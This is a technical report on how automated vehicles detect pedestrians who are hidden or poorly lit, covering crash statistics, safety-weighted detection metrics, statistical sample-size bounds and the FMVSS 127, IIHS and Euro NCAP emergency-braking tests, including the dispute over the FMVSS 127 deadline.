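A human driver can miss a pedestrian in full view for reasons that don't apply to a camera. In the American data, the driver was distracted in 12% of crashes and looked but didn't see the pedestrian in another 6%. The car's bodywork also hides people from the driver. *Effects of driver direct visibility in passenger vehicles* (Hu and Cicchino, 2026) measured the view from the driver's seat for 168 combinations of vehicle model and redesign year and linked the measurements to crashes in seven states.

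In a comparison of crashes in which the car was turning with crashes in which it was going straight, the odds that the crash was a left turn were 75% higher when more than 30% of the view on the driver's side was blind than when 20% or less was. There was no significant association for right turns. The pillar beside the windscreen is one cause of these blind zones, but it doesn't block the view of a camera mounted at the top of the windscreen. The car may therefore easily detect a pedestrian whom the pillar hides from the driver.

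Nobody can yet remove such cases from national crash statistics. *Pedestrian and Cyclist Safety* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that data on blind-zone size aren't readily available and that the Department of Transportation has no settled method for measuring blind zones. The department agreed to choose a method but rejected a recommendation to analyse the risks fully.

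Automation would also change the mix of crashes. In Germany, roughly 41 of every 100 crossing crashes involve an obstruction. If an automated system prevented 80% of the unobstructed crashes and 30% of the obstructed ones, about 12 unobstructed and 29 obstructed crashes would remain, and the obstructed share would rise from 41% to 71%. Those prevention rates are invented, but any system that avoids visible people better than hidden ones will raise the share. If the system also performed badly in the dark, unobstructed night-time crashes would remain common and the obstructed share would rise less.

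Crash records also usually note only whether something blocked the view of the pedestrian, not how much of the pedestrian was hidden. A hedge that hides a man's legs and a lorry that hides him completely can both be recorded as obstructions. Better recall on heavily occluded people could help only in the first case, and the records don't show how many crashes are like it.

Whether police record an obstruction often depends on what the driver says. A driver who hits someone has a reason to claim that a parked car blocked the view. In fatal crashes, the victim can't describe the scene, and many drivers leave without describing it. Hit-and-run drivers accounted for 24% of American pedestrian deaths in 2024. Police may therefore overlook obstructions more often in fatal crashes than in minor ones, which would exaggerate the difference between the 8% and 13% in the American data.

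### Crashes photographed by the car

Images from the car's own camera avoid some of these problems. Petersson and colleagues had images from 33 crossing crashes between 2022 and 2024 involving Volvos with driver assistance that detects pedestrians. In 10 of the 33, something blocked the view shortly before the pedestrian stepped out in front of the car: moving or stopped vehicles in eight cases, a parked vehicle in one, and a signpost or fence in one. In six of the 33, another pedestrian or cyclist was within seven metres of the victim, which may have made detection harder.

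The other 23 crashes are perhaps more surprising, because the cars were equipped to detect pedestrians and no obstruction was recorded as hiding the person. The detector may have missed the person or found them too late for the car to stop, or the driver may have overridden the system. Petersson and colleagues used no sensor data beyond the images, so they couldn't tell which of these happened.

The 30% obstructed share is a rough figure. Even for a random sample of 33, the 95% interval would run from 17% to 47%, and this sample wasn't random. A second small group consisted of 19 insured crashes in Sweden involving cars with similar driver assistance, and 12 of them had an obstruction. Both groups also include only crashes that the system failed to prevent. If the system had prevented most of the easy crashes, one would expect a high obstructed share among the rest, but the images can't show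 how many it prevented.

These cars had human drivers, so the images also provide little evidence about automated vehicles. A useful crash record for an automated vehicle would give the share of the pedestrian's body visible in each frame and the times of first detection and first braking. If researchers also had these measurements for pedestrians the car passed safely, they could estimate all four factors in the formula separately.

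### Which hardest cases dominate

Whether the hardest cases account for most of the risk depends on whether "hard" includes darkness and whether one counts injuries or deaths. The datasets that record both obstruction and light don't show, for every group, how many obstructed crashes happened in the dark. The combined share of crashes that involved obstruction, darkness or both must therefore lie between the larger of the two shares, if all the obstructed crashes happened in the dark, and their sum, if none did.

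| Crashes | Obstructed view | Dark | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| German straight crossing crashes with injuries | 41% | 28%, including dusk and dawn | 41–69% |
| American pedestrian crashes, all severities | 13% | 38% | 38–51% |
| American pedestrian crashes, fatal | 8% | 76% | 76–84% |

The German in-depth data support a moderate version of the claim: hidden people make up a large minority of those injured while crossing. Adding people hit in the dark could make this a majority. The Swedish insurer's data support a slightly stronger version, since there were obstructions in about half of the crossing crashes where the files show whether there was one. UDV's results support a weaker version, since they cover only obstruction by parked vehicles.

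The American data on injuries give the claim little support, even with darkness included, unless police overlook a great many obstructions. The American data on deaths support it strongly, but almost entirely because of darkness. The Swedish data on deaths also give it some support, but the majority that occurred at night, dusk or dawn is smaller, and there are too few cases to be sure it is a majority. In the Volvo images, most victims had nothing recorded in front of them, which is evidence against the claim if "hard" means obstructed.

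None of these datasets can show whether people who are less than about 65% visible account for most of the risk, which is the version of the claim that matters most for detector benchmarks. To test this, investigators would have to record how much of each pedestrian was in view while the car still had time to brake.

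## Scoring missed pedestrians by danger

Recorded drives can help show which missed pedestrians were in danger, because they contain each person's position and movement and the car's speed. Several research groups have used this information to make some misses count more than others.

In a 2022 paper that they posted online in November 2025, Feifel and colleagues argued for scoring missed pedestrians by danger. They argue that missing someone in a distant crowd matters less than missing someone directly in front of the car, although both misses count equally in the usual scores. This is also an objection to putting much weight on heavy occlusion. If most heavily occluded people in benchmark images stand far away in crowds, a detector's poor recall on them is a poor measure of danger.

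### Foreground, background and occlusion

Feifel and colleagues sorted 2,549 people in the CityPersons validation images into five categories.

| Category | Who belongs to it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Clearly visible, at least 190 pixels tall | 348 |
| Background | Clearly visible, under 190 pixels tall | 1,269 |
| Environmental occlusion | Mostly behind things such as cars, signs or plants | 364 |
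| Crowd occlusion | Largely behind other people | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | Behind both | 130 |

The three occluded categories together hold 932 people, or 37%. Fewer than one person in seven is in the foreground.

The 190-pixel limit corresponds to an adult 22 metres away, the distance the team calculated for an emergency stop from 30 km/h. That distance consists of 12 metres of braking, 4 metres travelled while the system processes the image, 4 metres between the car's rear axle and its front, and a 2-metre margin. The braking figure assumes a very slippery road. On a dry road, where a car can brake at 8 m/s², 22 metres would be enough to stop from about 47 km/h.

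But a child 1.1 metres tall reaches 190 pixels only within about 14 metres, so the same child standing 18 metres ahead in plain view counts as background.

The team trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four backbones, and compared their average LAMR in different categories. The last column counts only "ghost detections", which are false positives that aren't close to a real person.

| Backbone | Reasonable subset | Background | Foreground | Foreground, ghost detections only |
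|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The detectors rank the same on the reasonable subset as in the background, where most of the subset's pedestrians are. In the foreground, FPN-ResNet-50 moves from last place to second, and with ghost detections only, MDLA-UP-34 drops from second to last. But the same backbone ranks first in every column, and many of the foreground differences are within the variation between training runs. In these results, the standard score is a poor guide to foreground performance among similar detectors, but it still identifies the best one.

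At a confidence threshold of 0.01, the loosest used, 37 of the 44 detectors found all 348 foreground people, and the other seven each missed one (0.29%). But every detector produced at least 0.48 ghost detections per image at the setting it needed to reach its lowest foreground miss rate.

### The person behind the nearby car

These near-perfect results cover only people who are easy to see. Feifel and colleagues define a safety-critical pedestrian as anyone in the foreground, which excludes highly occluded people. Someone about to emerge from behind a nearby car therefore doesn't count as safety-critical, and missing that person doesn't affect a detector's foreground score.

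Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h. A girl 1.1 metres tall stands behind the bonnet of a parked car, 12 metres ahead of the moving car and one metre to the side of its path. The bonnet covers about 80% of her bounding box, which is over the 70% limit for environmental occlusion, so she doesn't count as foreground.

The man between the parked cars in the earlier example, who is 45% occluded, would probably stay in the foreground. The exclusion mainly affects people who are mostly hidden. The exact cutoff is uncertain because the published formulas contain a mistake. Taken literally, they put every occluded person in the ambiguous category and leave the other two empty.

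Feifel and colleagues don't report how many of the 932 occluded people were near the car. If the share were the same as among clearly visible people, about 200 would have been within the 22-metre limit. A detector that missed 30% of them would miss about 60 people, compared with about 16 in the foreground at a miss rate of 4.5%. Many of the missed people in both groups might be in no danger.

A criterion based on distance and path would include the girl and still exclude the distant crowd. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) call a pedestrian critical if the area the pedestrian could reach overlaps the area the car could occupy. They assume the pedestrian moves at 2.8 metres per second, a fast walk, and can change direction at any moment. They also count anyone on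 the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance.

In two seconds, the girl could reach any point within 5.6 metres, and the car travels about 17 metres. The areas they could reach overlap, so she is critical. A woman in the back row of a crowd 60 metres ahead isn't critical, because the car can't get near her in that time. This classification doesn't depend on how much of either person the camera can see.

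Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the criterion on simulated accident scenes. Time to collision, the most common alternative, is calculated as if everyone keeps moving as they are now, so it misses people standing at the kerb. Time to collision identified only 3% of the pedestrians labelled as critical. The new criterion identified 45%, and 96% of the people it flagged were labelled as critical. It still missed more than half, even though the labels came partly from a similar calculation of reachable areas, which favours it.

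The criterion also can't distinguish a girl about to run from a man waiting for a bus, since both could reach the road. On a busy street it would flag most people on the near pavement. It is useful for deciding which missed pedestrians to count, but it doesn't estimate how likely the car is to hit each of them, which is the least certain factor in the risk formula.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) also excludes occluded objects from a score intended to reflect safety, which it calls "planning-aware" average precision. Applied to pedestrians, this filter would remove the girl from the score. It makes sense for a parked car behind another parked car, because the hidden car can't affect the driving.

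### Scores that count the likely injury

A collision usually does more harm to a pedestrian than to a lorry. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020) combined the quality of the detections with the severity of the collisions that misses could cause. A copy appeared online in December 2025, five years after the conference version, so the paper can look newer than it is.

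The score runs from 0 to 1. It starts from the usual measures of how many objects the system finds and how well its boxes fit, with stricter requirements for nearby objects. The method then predicts where the car and every labelled object will be over the car's stopping time plus 10%. A missed object is safety-critical if its predicted path brings it closer to the car than a set safety distance. The worst such miss in each frame determines a factor that multiplies the score: 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for a risk of serious injuries and 0 for a high probability of death. Slow detection lowers the score further.

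In an example from KITTI, a detector finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. Two of the four missed objects are safety-critical, and the car would probably kill one of them, a cyclist, so the safety score is 0. Volk and colleagues increased the speeds in this scene to create a hypothetical collision that illustrates the method.

A score of zero also doesn't show how much a detector missed, since missing only the cyclist would give the same score as missing all nine objects. At the other extreme, a detector with a recall of only 14% scored 0.79 in a simulated rural scene, near the top of the range that Volk and colleagues label "very good". The scene contained two objects, and one was too far away to matter. The label may be fair for that scene, but it would be dangerous to apply it to the detector in general.

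The method doesn't exclude people for being occluded. Because it predicts movement, someone already walking towards the road is easier to classify as critical than someone standing still behind a bonnet, whose classification depends on the safety distance to the side.

*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) uses a more gradual scale. It weights each object by its distance from the car, how close the two would come, and how soon. The detector earns the weight if it finds the object and loses it otherwise. Unlike a single multiplier, this lets several moderately dangerous misses add up.

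### Scores based on the car's plan

A miss can only cause harm by changing what the car does. To measure this change, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on nuScenes recordings to predict where a car will drive over the next four seconds, given a map and the objects around it. They ran it twice on each scene, once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's output. The score measures how much the two predictions differ and is zero if they are identical.

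The score therefore gives no penalty for missing a parked car in a distant car park, and nobody has to choose a distance limit. The team also showed people scenes in which this score and the standard nuScenes score ranked the severity of errors differently, and people agreed with the new score 79% of the time. This is evidence that the score matches human intuition, but the study didn't test whether it predicts collisions.

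The planner is the weak point, because the position it rated most likely was exactly right in only 19% of cases, on a grid of 30-centimetre squares, and was off by 1.27 metres on average. It also learned from ordinary driving, in which people on the pavement rarely affect a car's path. If the planner drives past the girl behind the bonnet at the same speed whether or not it has her position, the detector is not penalised for missing her.

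*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out another problem. The size of a change in the car's behaviour doesn't always match the harm it causes. A car that takes the left lane instead of the right one may end up three metres from its original path with no harm done, while one that passes a pedestrian 80 centimetres closer than planned may hit them. The paper therefore measures how much worse the resulting plan is by the planner's own standards, such as its penalty for collisions. This fixes the mismatch only if the planner assigns sensible penalties to rare events.

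### Whether the car could still stop

Instead of simulating a plan, one can calculate how hard the car would have to brake once it detected the missed object. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, do this for every frame in which the detector misses something and keep the highest value. For a stationary object $R$ metres ahead of a car moving at speed $v$, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the braking needed is

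$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R-0.3v)}$$

The result is capped at 10 m/s², roughly the limit of tyre grip. Values below 2 count as safe, 2 to 4 as moderate, 4 to 6 as critical and anything higher as imminent.

This measure and the change of plan can produce different results for the same scene. For example, the scene with the girl behind the bonnet and the woman in the distant crowd could also include a man crossing the road in plain view 20 metres ahead. The car is still travelling at 30 km/h.

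A simplified version of the plan-based score assumes that the planner's prediction of the car's position two seconds ahead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. If missing a person shifts the centre of that curve by $\Delta x$ metres, the score for that moment is $(\Delta x)^2/(2 \times 1.5^2)$. A cautious planner that has the girl's position slows to 20 km/h, which leaves the car 3.6 metres further back after two seconds. Any planner that has the man's position brakes at 2 m/s², which leaves the car 4 metres further back.

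| Missed person | Plan score, cautious planner | Plan score, planner that ignores people off the road | Braking needed if detected now | Braking needed if detected one second later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl behind the bonnet, 12 m | 2.9 | 0 | 3.7 m/s² | 10 m/s² (capped) |
| Man crossing in plain view, 20 m | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² |
| Woman in the crowd, 60 m | 0 | 0 | 0.6 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² |

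Both measures match Feifel and colleagues' assessment of the woman in the crowd, but they differ on the girl. Under the plan score, missing her is either nearly as bad as missing the man or harmless, depending on the planner. The braking score ranks her first, and after one more second the car could no longer stop before reaching her.

The braking formula treats a girl standing beside the road as if she were already in it. Kaul and colleagues first check whether the detector's car and the object could meet, but that check ignores lanes and road edges, so it lets almost everything through. About 90% of the missed cars they rated critical or worse on nuScenes weren't in the path of the detector's car, and were typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check, which assumed everyone would keep their current course, kept only 2% of the misses, but it would also drop the girl because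 she is standing still.

Across two datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the team's thresholds for a critical error. This supports the view that most detection errors are harmless, but the evaluation covered only cars and trucks. Pedestrians change direction more easily and appear from behind smaller objects, so the share of harmless errors could be quite different for pedestrians.

Detectors can also be trained with such weights. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) weights each pedestrian by the time until a possible collision and by distance. Distance matters separately because a slow car has a long time to collision even with someone right beside it.

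### Checking each hard condition separately

All these scores pool easy and hard conditions. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a protocol that divides the data into "slices", one for each condition that might cause trouble, and reports how much evidence there is for each.

A language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, suggested dangerous conditions for pedestrian detection. Hüger reviewed the list and kept six that software could tag automatically. Each condition's weight reflects how severe a miss would be, how common the condition is, how hard detection is and how easily people might trust the system too much. The weights are 0.23 for vehicle occlusion, 0.19 for night, 0.15 for small or distant pedestrians, 0.11 for glare, 0.08 for crowds and 0.05 for motion blur. An image's score is the sum of the weights that apply to it, and engineers examine the highest-scoring images first.

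Hüger tested this with YOLOv8n, a very small detector, on 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings. The aim was to choose 200 images that included as many failures as possible, where a failure is an image that belongs to at least one slice and contains at least one missed pedestrian. Failures made up 34.0% of the images chosen at random, 35.0% of those chosen by simple hand-written rules and 98.5% of those chosen by the risk scores.

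Most of this improvement follows from the definition, which counts only images belonging to a slice as failures. Only 366 of the 1,000 images belonged to one, so a random selection of 200 would be expected to include about 73 of them, and it contained 68 failures. Picking 200 images at random from the 366 would therefore have given a failure rate of about 93%, and ranking them by weight adds only the last few points. The detector was also so weak, with a recall of 4.5% on the random set, that almost any image with pedestrians contained a miss.

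The tags are a more serious limitation. The software tags an image for vehicle occlusion when the detector's box for a person is close to its box for a vehicle, and for small pedestrians when the person's box is small. If the detector misses everyone in an image, that image gets neither tag, so the protocol can leave out the hidden people it is meant to find. This also helps explain why recall was higher on the supposedly harder images, at 12.7%, than on the random ones. Hüger acknowledges that the tags are approximate and partly depend on the detector. Labels made by people, or boxes from a separate lidar system, would avoid much of the problem.

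The protocol is more convincing as a way of reporting gaps. The collection contained two night images (0.2%) and three glare images (0.3%). The selection included both of the night images but none of the glare images. Hüger's rule is to publish the results anyway but state that they provide little evidence about those conditions.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, quantify such gaps. Their method counts successes and failures separately for each combination of conditions, and each combination has an uncertainty of $2/(n+2)$ after $n$ observations. The uncertainty is 10% after 18 observations and 1% after 198. The method weights each combination by how often the car is expected to encounter it. Rain or no rain, strong or light wind, and day or night already make eight combinations, so each added condition leaves less data in each group.

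### How many people a rare slice needs

Suppose a detector finds everyone in a slice. The number of people needed to show, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate there is below $\alpha$ is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \approx \frac{3}{\alpha}$$

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, use this bound to work out how much data a safety claim for a lidar detector requires. Applied to recall, and extended to the case of a single miss, it gives:

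| Recall to be shown | People needed if the detector misses nobody | People needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Accepting less confidence only slightly reduces the number of trials needed. To show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, a system needs 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three, as listed in *CORE-RL* (2026).

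By this calculation, a detector that finds all 348 foreground people in CityPersons has shown a recall of at least 99.1%, well short of 99.9%. Even that lower bound is somewhat optimistic, because Feifel and colleagues used the same images to choose which version of each detector to keep.

Real detectors miss some people in hard slices, so the test needs more people to show that recall is above 95%. If the true recall is 97%, a test with roughly 320 people has an even chance of showing this. If the true recall is 70%, more data will only confirm that the detector is below 95%.

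Finding enough of these pedestrians is harder than calculating how many are needed. If one labelled pedestrian in a thousand is a mostly hidden child at night, a random collection needs about 300,000 pedestrians to include 299 such children. At that rate, the 2,549 people that Feifel and colleagues sorted would include two or three. Recording more at night near schools and playgrounds would be far cheaper than recording more of everything, as long as the overall risk estimate then weights these children by how often they actually appear on the road.

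The pedestrians also have to be independent observations. Patel and Jung tested whether a confidence setting chosen under one condition still kept false detections of cars within a limit under another. When they treated every frame as independent, they found that some settings broke the limit at long range or in rain. When they treated each continuous recording as one observation, neither KITTI nor nuScenes had enough recordings to show that any of the limits was met. Pedestrian subsets are smaller than car subsets, so the shortage is probably worse for pedestrians.

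A detector that misses a mostly hidden person in one frame tends to miss them in the next, so treating frames as independent can also make a detector look far safer than it is. *The missing link* (2021) counts misses over a whole encounter of up to 55 frames and treats 14 or more as a failure. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 10% of frames would fail in only 0.08% of encounters, and one that missed 30% would fail in about 81%. But if a detector missed 10% of frames because it missed one person in ten throughout the encounter, it would fail in 10% of encounters.

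## Official tests with hidden and poorly lit pedestrians

Regulators and rating organisations judge AEB with track tests in which engineers time a pedestrian dummy's movement so that the car will hit it unless the car brakes. Every pedestrian missed in these tests is therefore in danger. In some tests, parked cars hide a child dummy, and others take place in the dark.

### The American rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) is an American rule that will require AEB on new cars, vans, SUVs and light pickups. The official text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets out these pedestrian tests:

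| Pedestrian | Dummy | Car speed | Dummy speed | Overlap | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right | Adult | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | 25% | Day |
| Crossing from the right | Adult | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | 50% | Day, low beams, high beams |
| Crossing from the left | Adult | 10–60 km/h | 8 km/h | 50% | Day |
| Crossing from behind parked cars | Child | 10–50 km/h | 5 km/h | 50% | Day |
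| Standing in the car's path | Adult | 10–55 km/h | 0 | 25% | Day, low beams, high beams |
| Walking ahead of the car | Adult | 10–65 km/h | 5 km/h | 25% | Day, low beams, high beams |

Overlap is how far across the front of the car the dummy would be at impact, so 50% means the middle.

For the hidden-child test, engineers park two imitation cars one behind the other, a metre apart. Their sides are at least 2.2 metres from the test car's centreline, which leaves about 1.3 metres of clearance for a test car 1.8 metres wide. The child dummy starts four metres to the right of the centreline, a metre beyond the front parked car.

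The test car holds a steady speed from four seconds before the planned impact. A moving platform then carries the dummy across the road. Once the car warns or brakes, the test driver releases the accelerator but doesn't touch the brake pedal. To pass, the car has to give a warning and brake without touching the dummy.

By the sight-line geometry used earlier, if the car is travelling at 50 km/h and its camera is in the middle of the car, two metres behind the front bumper, the child comes into view about 1.65 seconds before impact. The bumper is then 23 metres away. Stopping takes 12 metres of hard braking, so the car can start braking almost 0.8 seconds after the child appears and still stop in time.

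The dummy moves at 5 km/h, a brisk walking pace. If the child ran at 3 metres per second, about twice as fast, it would come into view only 11 metres ahead of the bumper. A car that took 0.3 seconds to start braking would hit the child at about 33 km/h.

In the dark tests, the light on the track can't exceed 0.2 lux, while the daytime tests require at least 2,000 lux. Engineers run the dark tests with low beams and again with high beams. The adult crossing test at 50% overlap uses the same layout in daylight, with low beams and with high beams, so a difference in its results would show the effect of light alone. None of the rule's dark tests includes parked cars or a child.

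The tests also exclude rain, fog and a low sun ahead of the car, and they require clean sensors. But the tester can choose any speed within each range, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a system to a few known speeds.

Two further tests, both run at 80 km/h, check for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's braking. Neither test includes anything that looks like a person, so a manufacturer could make its pedestrian detector much more prone to false alarms and still pass both.

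### Rating tests at IIHS and Euro NCAP

IIHS tests cars for consumer ratings, so a poor result doesn't keep a car off the market. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, the hidden-child test takes place in daylight at 12 and 25 mph (about 20 and 40 km/h). The two adult tests take place in the dark. In one, an adult crosses the road in front of a car travelling at the same two speeds. In the other, an adult stands near the edge of the lane, and the car travels at 25 or 37 mph (40 or 60 km/h).

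IIHS describes the child in its test as running into the road, but its *P-AEB Test Protocol* (2019) set the dummy's speed at 5 km/h, the same speed as in the American rule. The protocol required five valid runs of each test. The adult dummy crossed at 25% overlap and the child dummy at 50%.

In the current programme, the child is small and hidden by parked cars in daylight, while the adult is tall, unobstructed and in the dark. Because size and lighting also differ, comparing a car's scores on the two tests can't show how much the parked cars affected its performance.

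IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* explains that the night tests leave out the hidden-child scenario because few children die as pedestrians at night. For a petition, however, IIHS (2022) tested nine vehicles in all three scenarios, including the hidden child, on a dark, covered track with no overhead lighting.

IIHS bases its scores on average speed reduction, so cars that pose very different dangers can score the same. Suppose one car stops in four runs from 40 km/h and hits the dummy at full speed in the fifth. Another hits it at 8 km/h in all five runs. Both slow by an average of 32 km/h, but about a third of adults hit at 40 km/h would suffer serious injuries, compared with very few at 8 km/h. Neither car would meet the no-contact requirement in FMVSS 127.

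Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, varies its layouts more. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes a child who runs out from behind an obstruction. The programme starts with a basic version of each scenario, extends it to other speeds and impact positions, and then adds complications it calls "robustness layers".

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives three variations on the hidden-child test, all with the larger obstructing vehicle one metre from the side of the test car. If the child moved at the walking pace used in the American rule, FMVSS 127, a car doing 50 km/h would have about 0.2 seconds less to respond than in that rule's layout.

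One variation starts the child three metres from the point of impact instead of four. This probably makes little difference to a camera, because the child reaches full speed at about the time it comes into view. Another puts the larger of the two parked vehicles next to the child, so the child's head is less likely to show above a bonnet. In the third, the child walks out between two vehicles, and a camera has to distinguish the child from the vehicle behind.

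Other layouts place a bin, a pole, bollards, parked bicycles or a second pedestrian just in front of a crossing adult's path. Of all the tests in the three programmes, these come closest to partial occlusion, since a bin can hide the adult's legs and leave the head in view. But the adult passes the object and comes into full view before reaching the car's path.

Euro NCAP also adds glare at night. On a track with street lights, it places an oncoming car, with its low beams on, just behind the crossing adult. MathWorks, which sells software for simulating the tests, lists the hidden child among four pedestrian scenarios that have both day and night versions. Euro NCAP therefore tests obstruction and darkness together, which neither FMVSS 127 nor the regular IIHS programme does.

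Euro NCAP awards points instead of a pass or fail. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance. Those 60 points cover collisions with cars, motorcycles and bicycles as well as pedestrians, so a car can score well overall and still hit the hidden child in some test runs.

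### The dispute over the deadline

As of December 2026, the FMVSS 127 compliance deadline is still 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. NHTSA has proposed delaying both dates by two years. The delay is not final, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published on 24 November, suggests that it is. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

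NHTSA issued its automatic emergency braking rule in May 2024 and estimated that it would prevent at least 360 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries a year. Carmakers asked for changes the following month. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the hidden-child test and clarified the requirements for warnings, but left most of the rule unchanged.

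The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court paused the case the next month while the new administration reconsidered the rule, and that the case was still on hold in April 2026. The Alliance's president had called the rule disastrous and predicted that it would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety.

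The worry about frustrated drivers has some basis. A car travelling at 60 km/h with a delay of 0.3 seconds needs about 22 metres to stop, so it has to detect the danger 1.3 seconds before impact. At that moment, an adult walking towards the middle of its path at 5 km/h is still about a metre outside the path, where someone about to stop at the kerb could also be. A system that brakes early enough to pass the test may therefore brake for some people who were never going to step out, and the rule's false-braking tests wouldn't reveal this.

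NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, instead attributes the delay to the technology, which he says hasn't progressed as much as the agency expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and whether the requirements are practicable.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the group finds the delay especially hard to understand while the government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

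The preliminary results are a reason to give carmakers more time for the dark and high-speed tests, even though these tests matter most, since about three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The results are a weaker reason to delay everything else, including the hidden-child test, which takes place in daylight at no more than 50 km/h. NHTSA could have postponed the harder tests and kept its 2029 deadline for the rest.

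### Results by day and night

Earlier track results support NHTSA's view that many cars would fail in the dark. FMVSS 127 requires cars to avoid hitting a crossing adult at speeds up to 60 km/h, both by day and at night. The average system in the 2018–2023 models could do that by day, but at night with low beams it could avoid the pedestrian only at speeds below 49 km/h.

Even those results are probably optimistic, because *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* excluded 1,025 of its 6,919 runs, including runs in which the car didn't brake automatically. It therefore describes how well the systems worked when they responded. It also covers only adult dummies, so it doesn't measure how much a parked car reduces the speed from which a system can stop.

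Mid-size models differed widely in night tests. *Pedestrian Detection Systems in Most Mid-Size Vehicles Fail After Dark* reports that every vehicle with a "basic" IIHS rating hit the dummy in the higher-speed tests, whether it was crossing or beside the lane. Vehicles that earned no rating hit it in every test, with both low and high beams. IIHS rated three Volkswagen SUVs on their daylight results because their systems used only radar.

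NHTSA reports that the 2026 Tesla Model Y built on or after 12 November 2025 was the first vehicle to pass all four driver-assistance tests newly added to its New Car Assessment Program, including one for pedestrian AEB. This program produces the star ratings that car buyers see and is separate from FMVSS 127.

The Model Y's result is some evidence that cars can pass strict pedestrian tests, but the fact that it passed first doesn't mean that other cars failed. NHTSA (2025) had postponed the new tests from the 2026 model year to 2027, so other manufacturers had little reason to hurry. The Miami Herald notes that NHTSA is also investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a separate driver-assistance system, fails to detect hazards or warn drivers in poor visibility.

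### What a pass shows

Passing the hidden-child test shows that a car's sensors, software and brakes can work together fast enough to avoid one child dummy in one layout. A benchmark score cannot show this, because a car whose detector has excellent recall may still brake too late.

But the test measures almost nothing about recall on partly hidden people. The walking dummy is partly hidden for only about 0.2 seconds, so it passes through every visibility bin in about four camera frames at 20 frames a second. At 50 km/h, a car whose detector never finds anyone less than fully visible would lose those 0.2 seconds but still have nearly 0.6 seconds before it had to brake. With the usual delay of 0.3 seconds, it would pass the test comfortably.

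The same detector would fail to recognise a child standing behind a bonnet with only her head showing, but none of the three programmes has a test in which a pedestrian stays partly hidden while the car approaches.

A failed test is equally hard to interpret. The detector may have missed the dummy, or it may have found it immediately but braking was delayed until a second sensor confirmed the detection. Euro NCAP records when braking starts, based on the car's deceleration, but this isn't the time of first detection.

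The number of runs is also small. If a car avoids the dummy in all five runs of an IIHS test, the bound used earlier for rare slices gives 95% confidence only that it would hit the dummy less than 45% of the time in the same layout. Showing a rate below 5% would take 59 runs without contact. Extra runs would probably be more useful if they varied the layout, as Euro NCAP does, because real children differ in height, clothing and movement. Clothing can matter a lot, since some cars in the AAA tests failed to detect a dummy in reflective clothing at night.

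No rule for automated vehicles appears to require evidence of how well a vehicle detects pedestrians at different levels of occlusion. The FMVSS 127 tests measure the outcome of each run, not what the detector found or when. NHTSA plans to ask for public comment on how to assess automated driving systems and expects to identify abilities it can check with objective, repeatable tests.

That kind of test would be well suited to measuring how well cars detect partly hidden people. Engineers on a track know exactly where the car, the obstacle and the dummy are, so they can calculate how much of the dummy is visible in every frame. They could place a child dummy behind panels of different heights, drive towards it, and record the distance at which the car first detects it. Manufacturers would have to give the engineers access to the detector's output, which none of the current tests requires.
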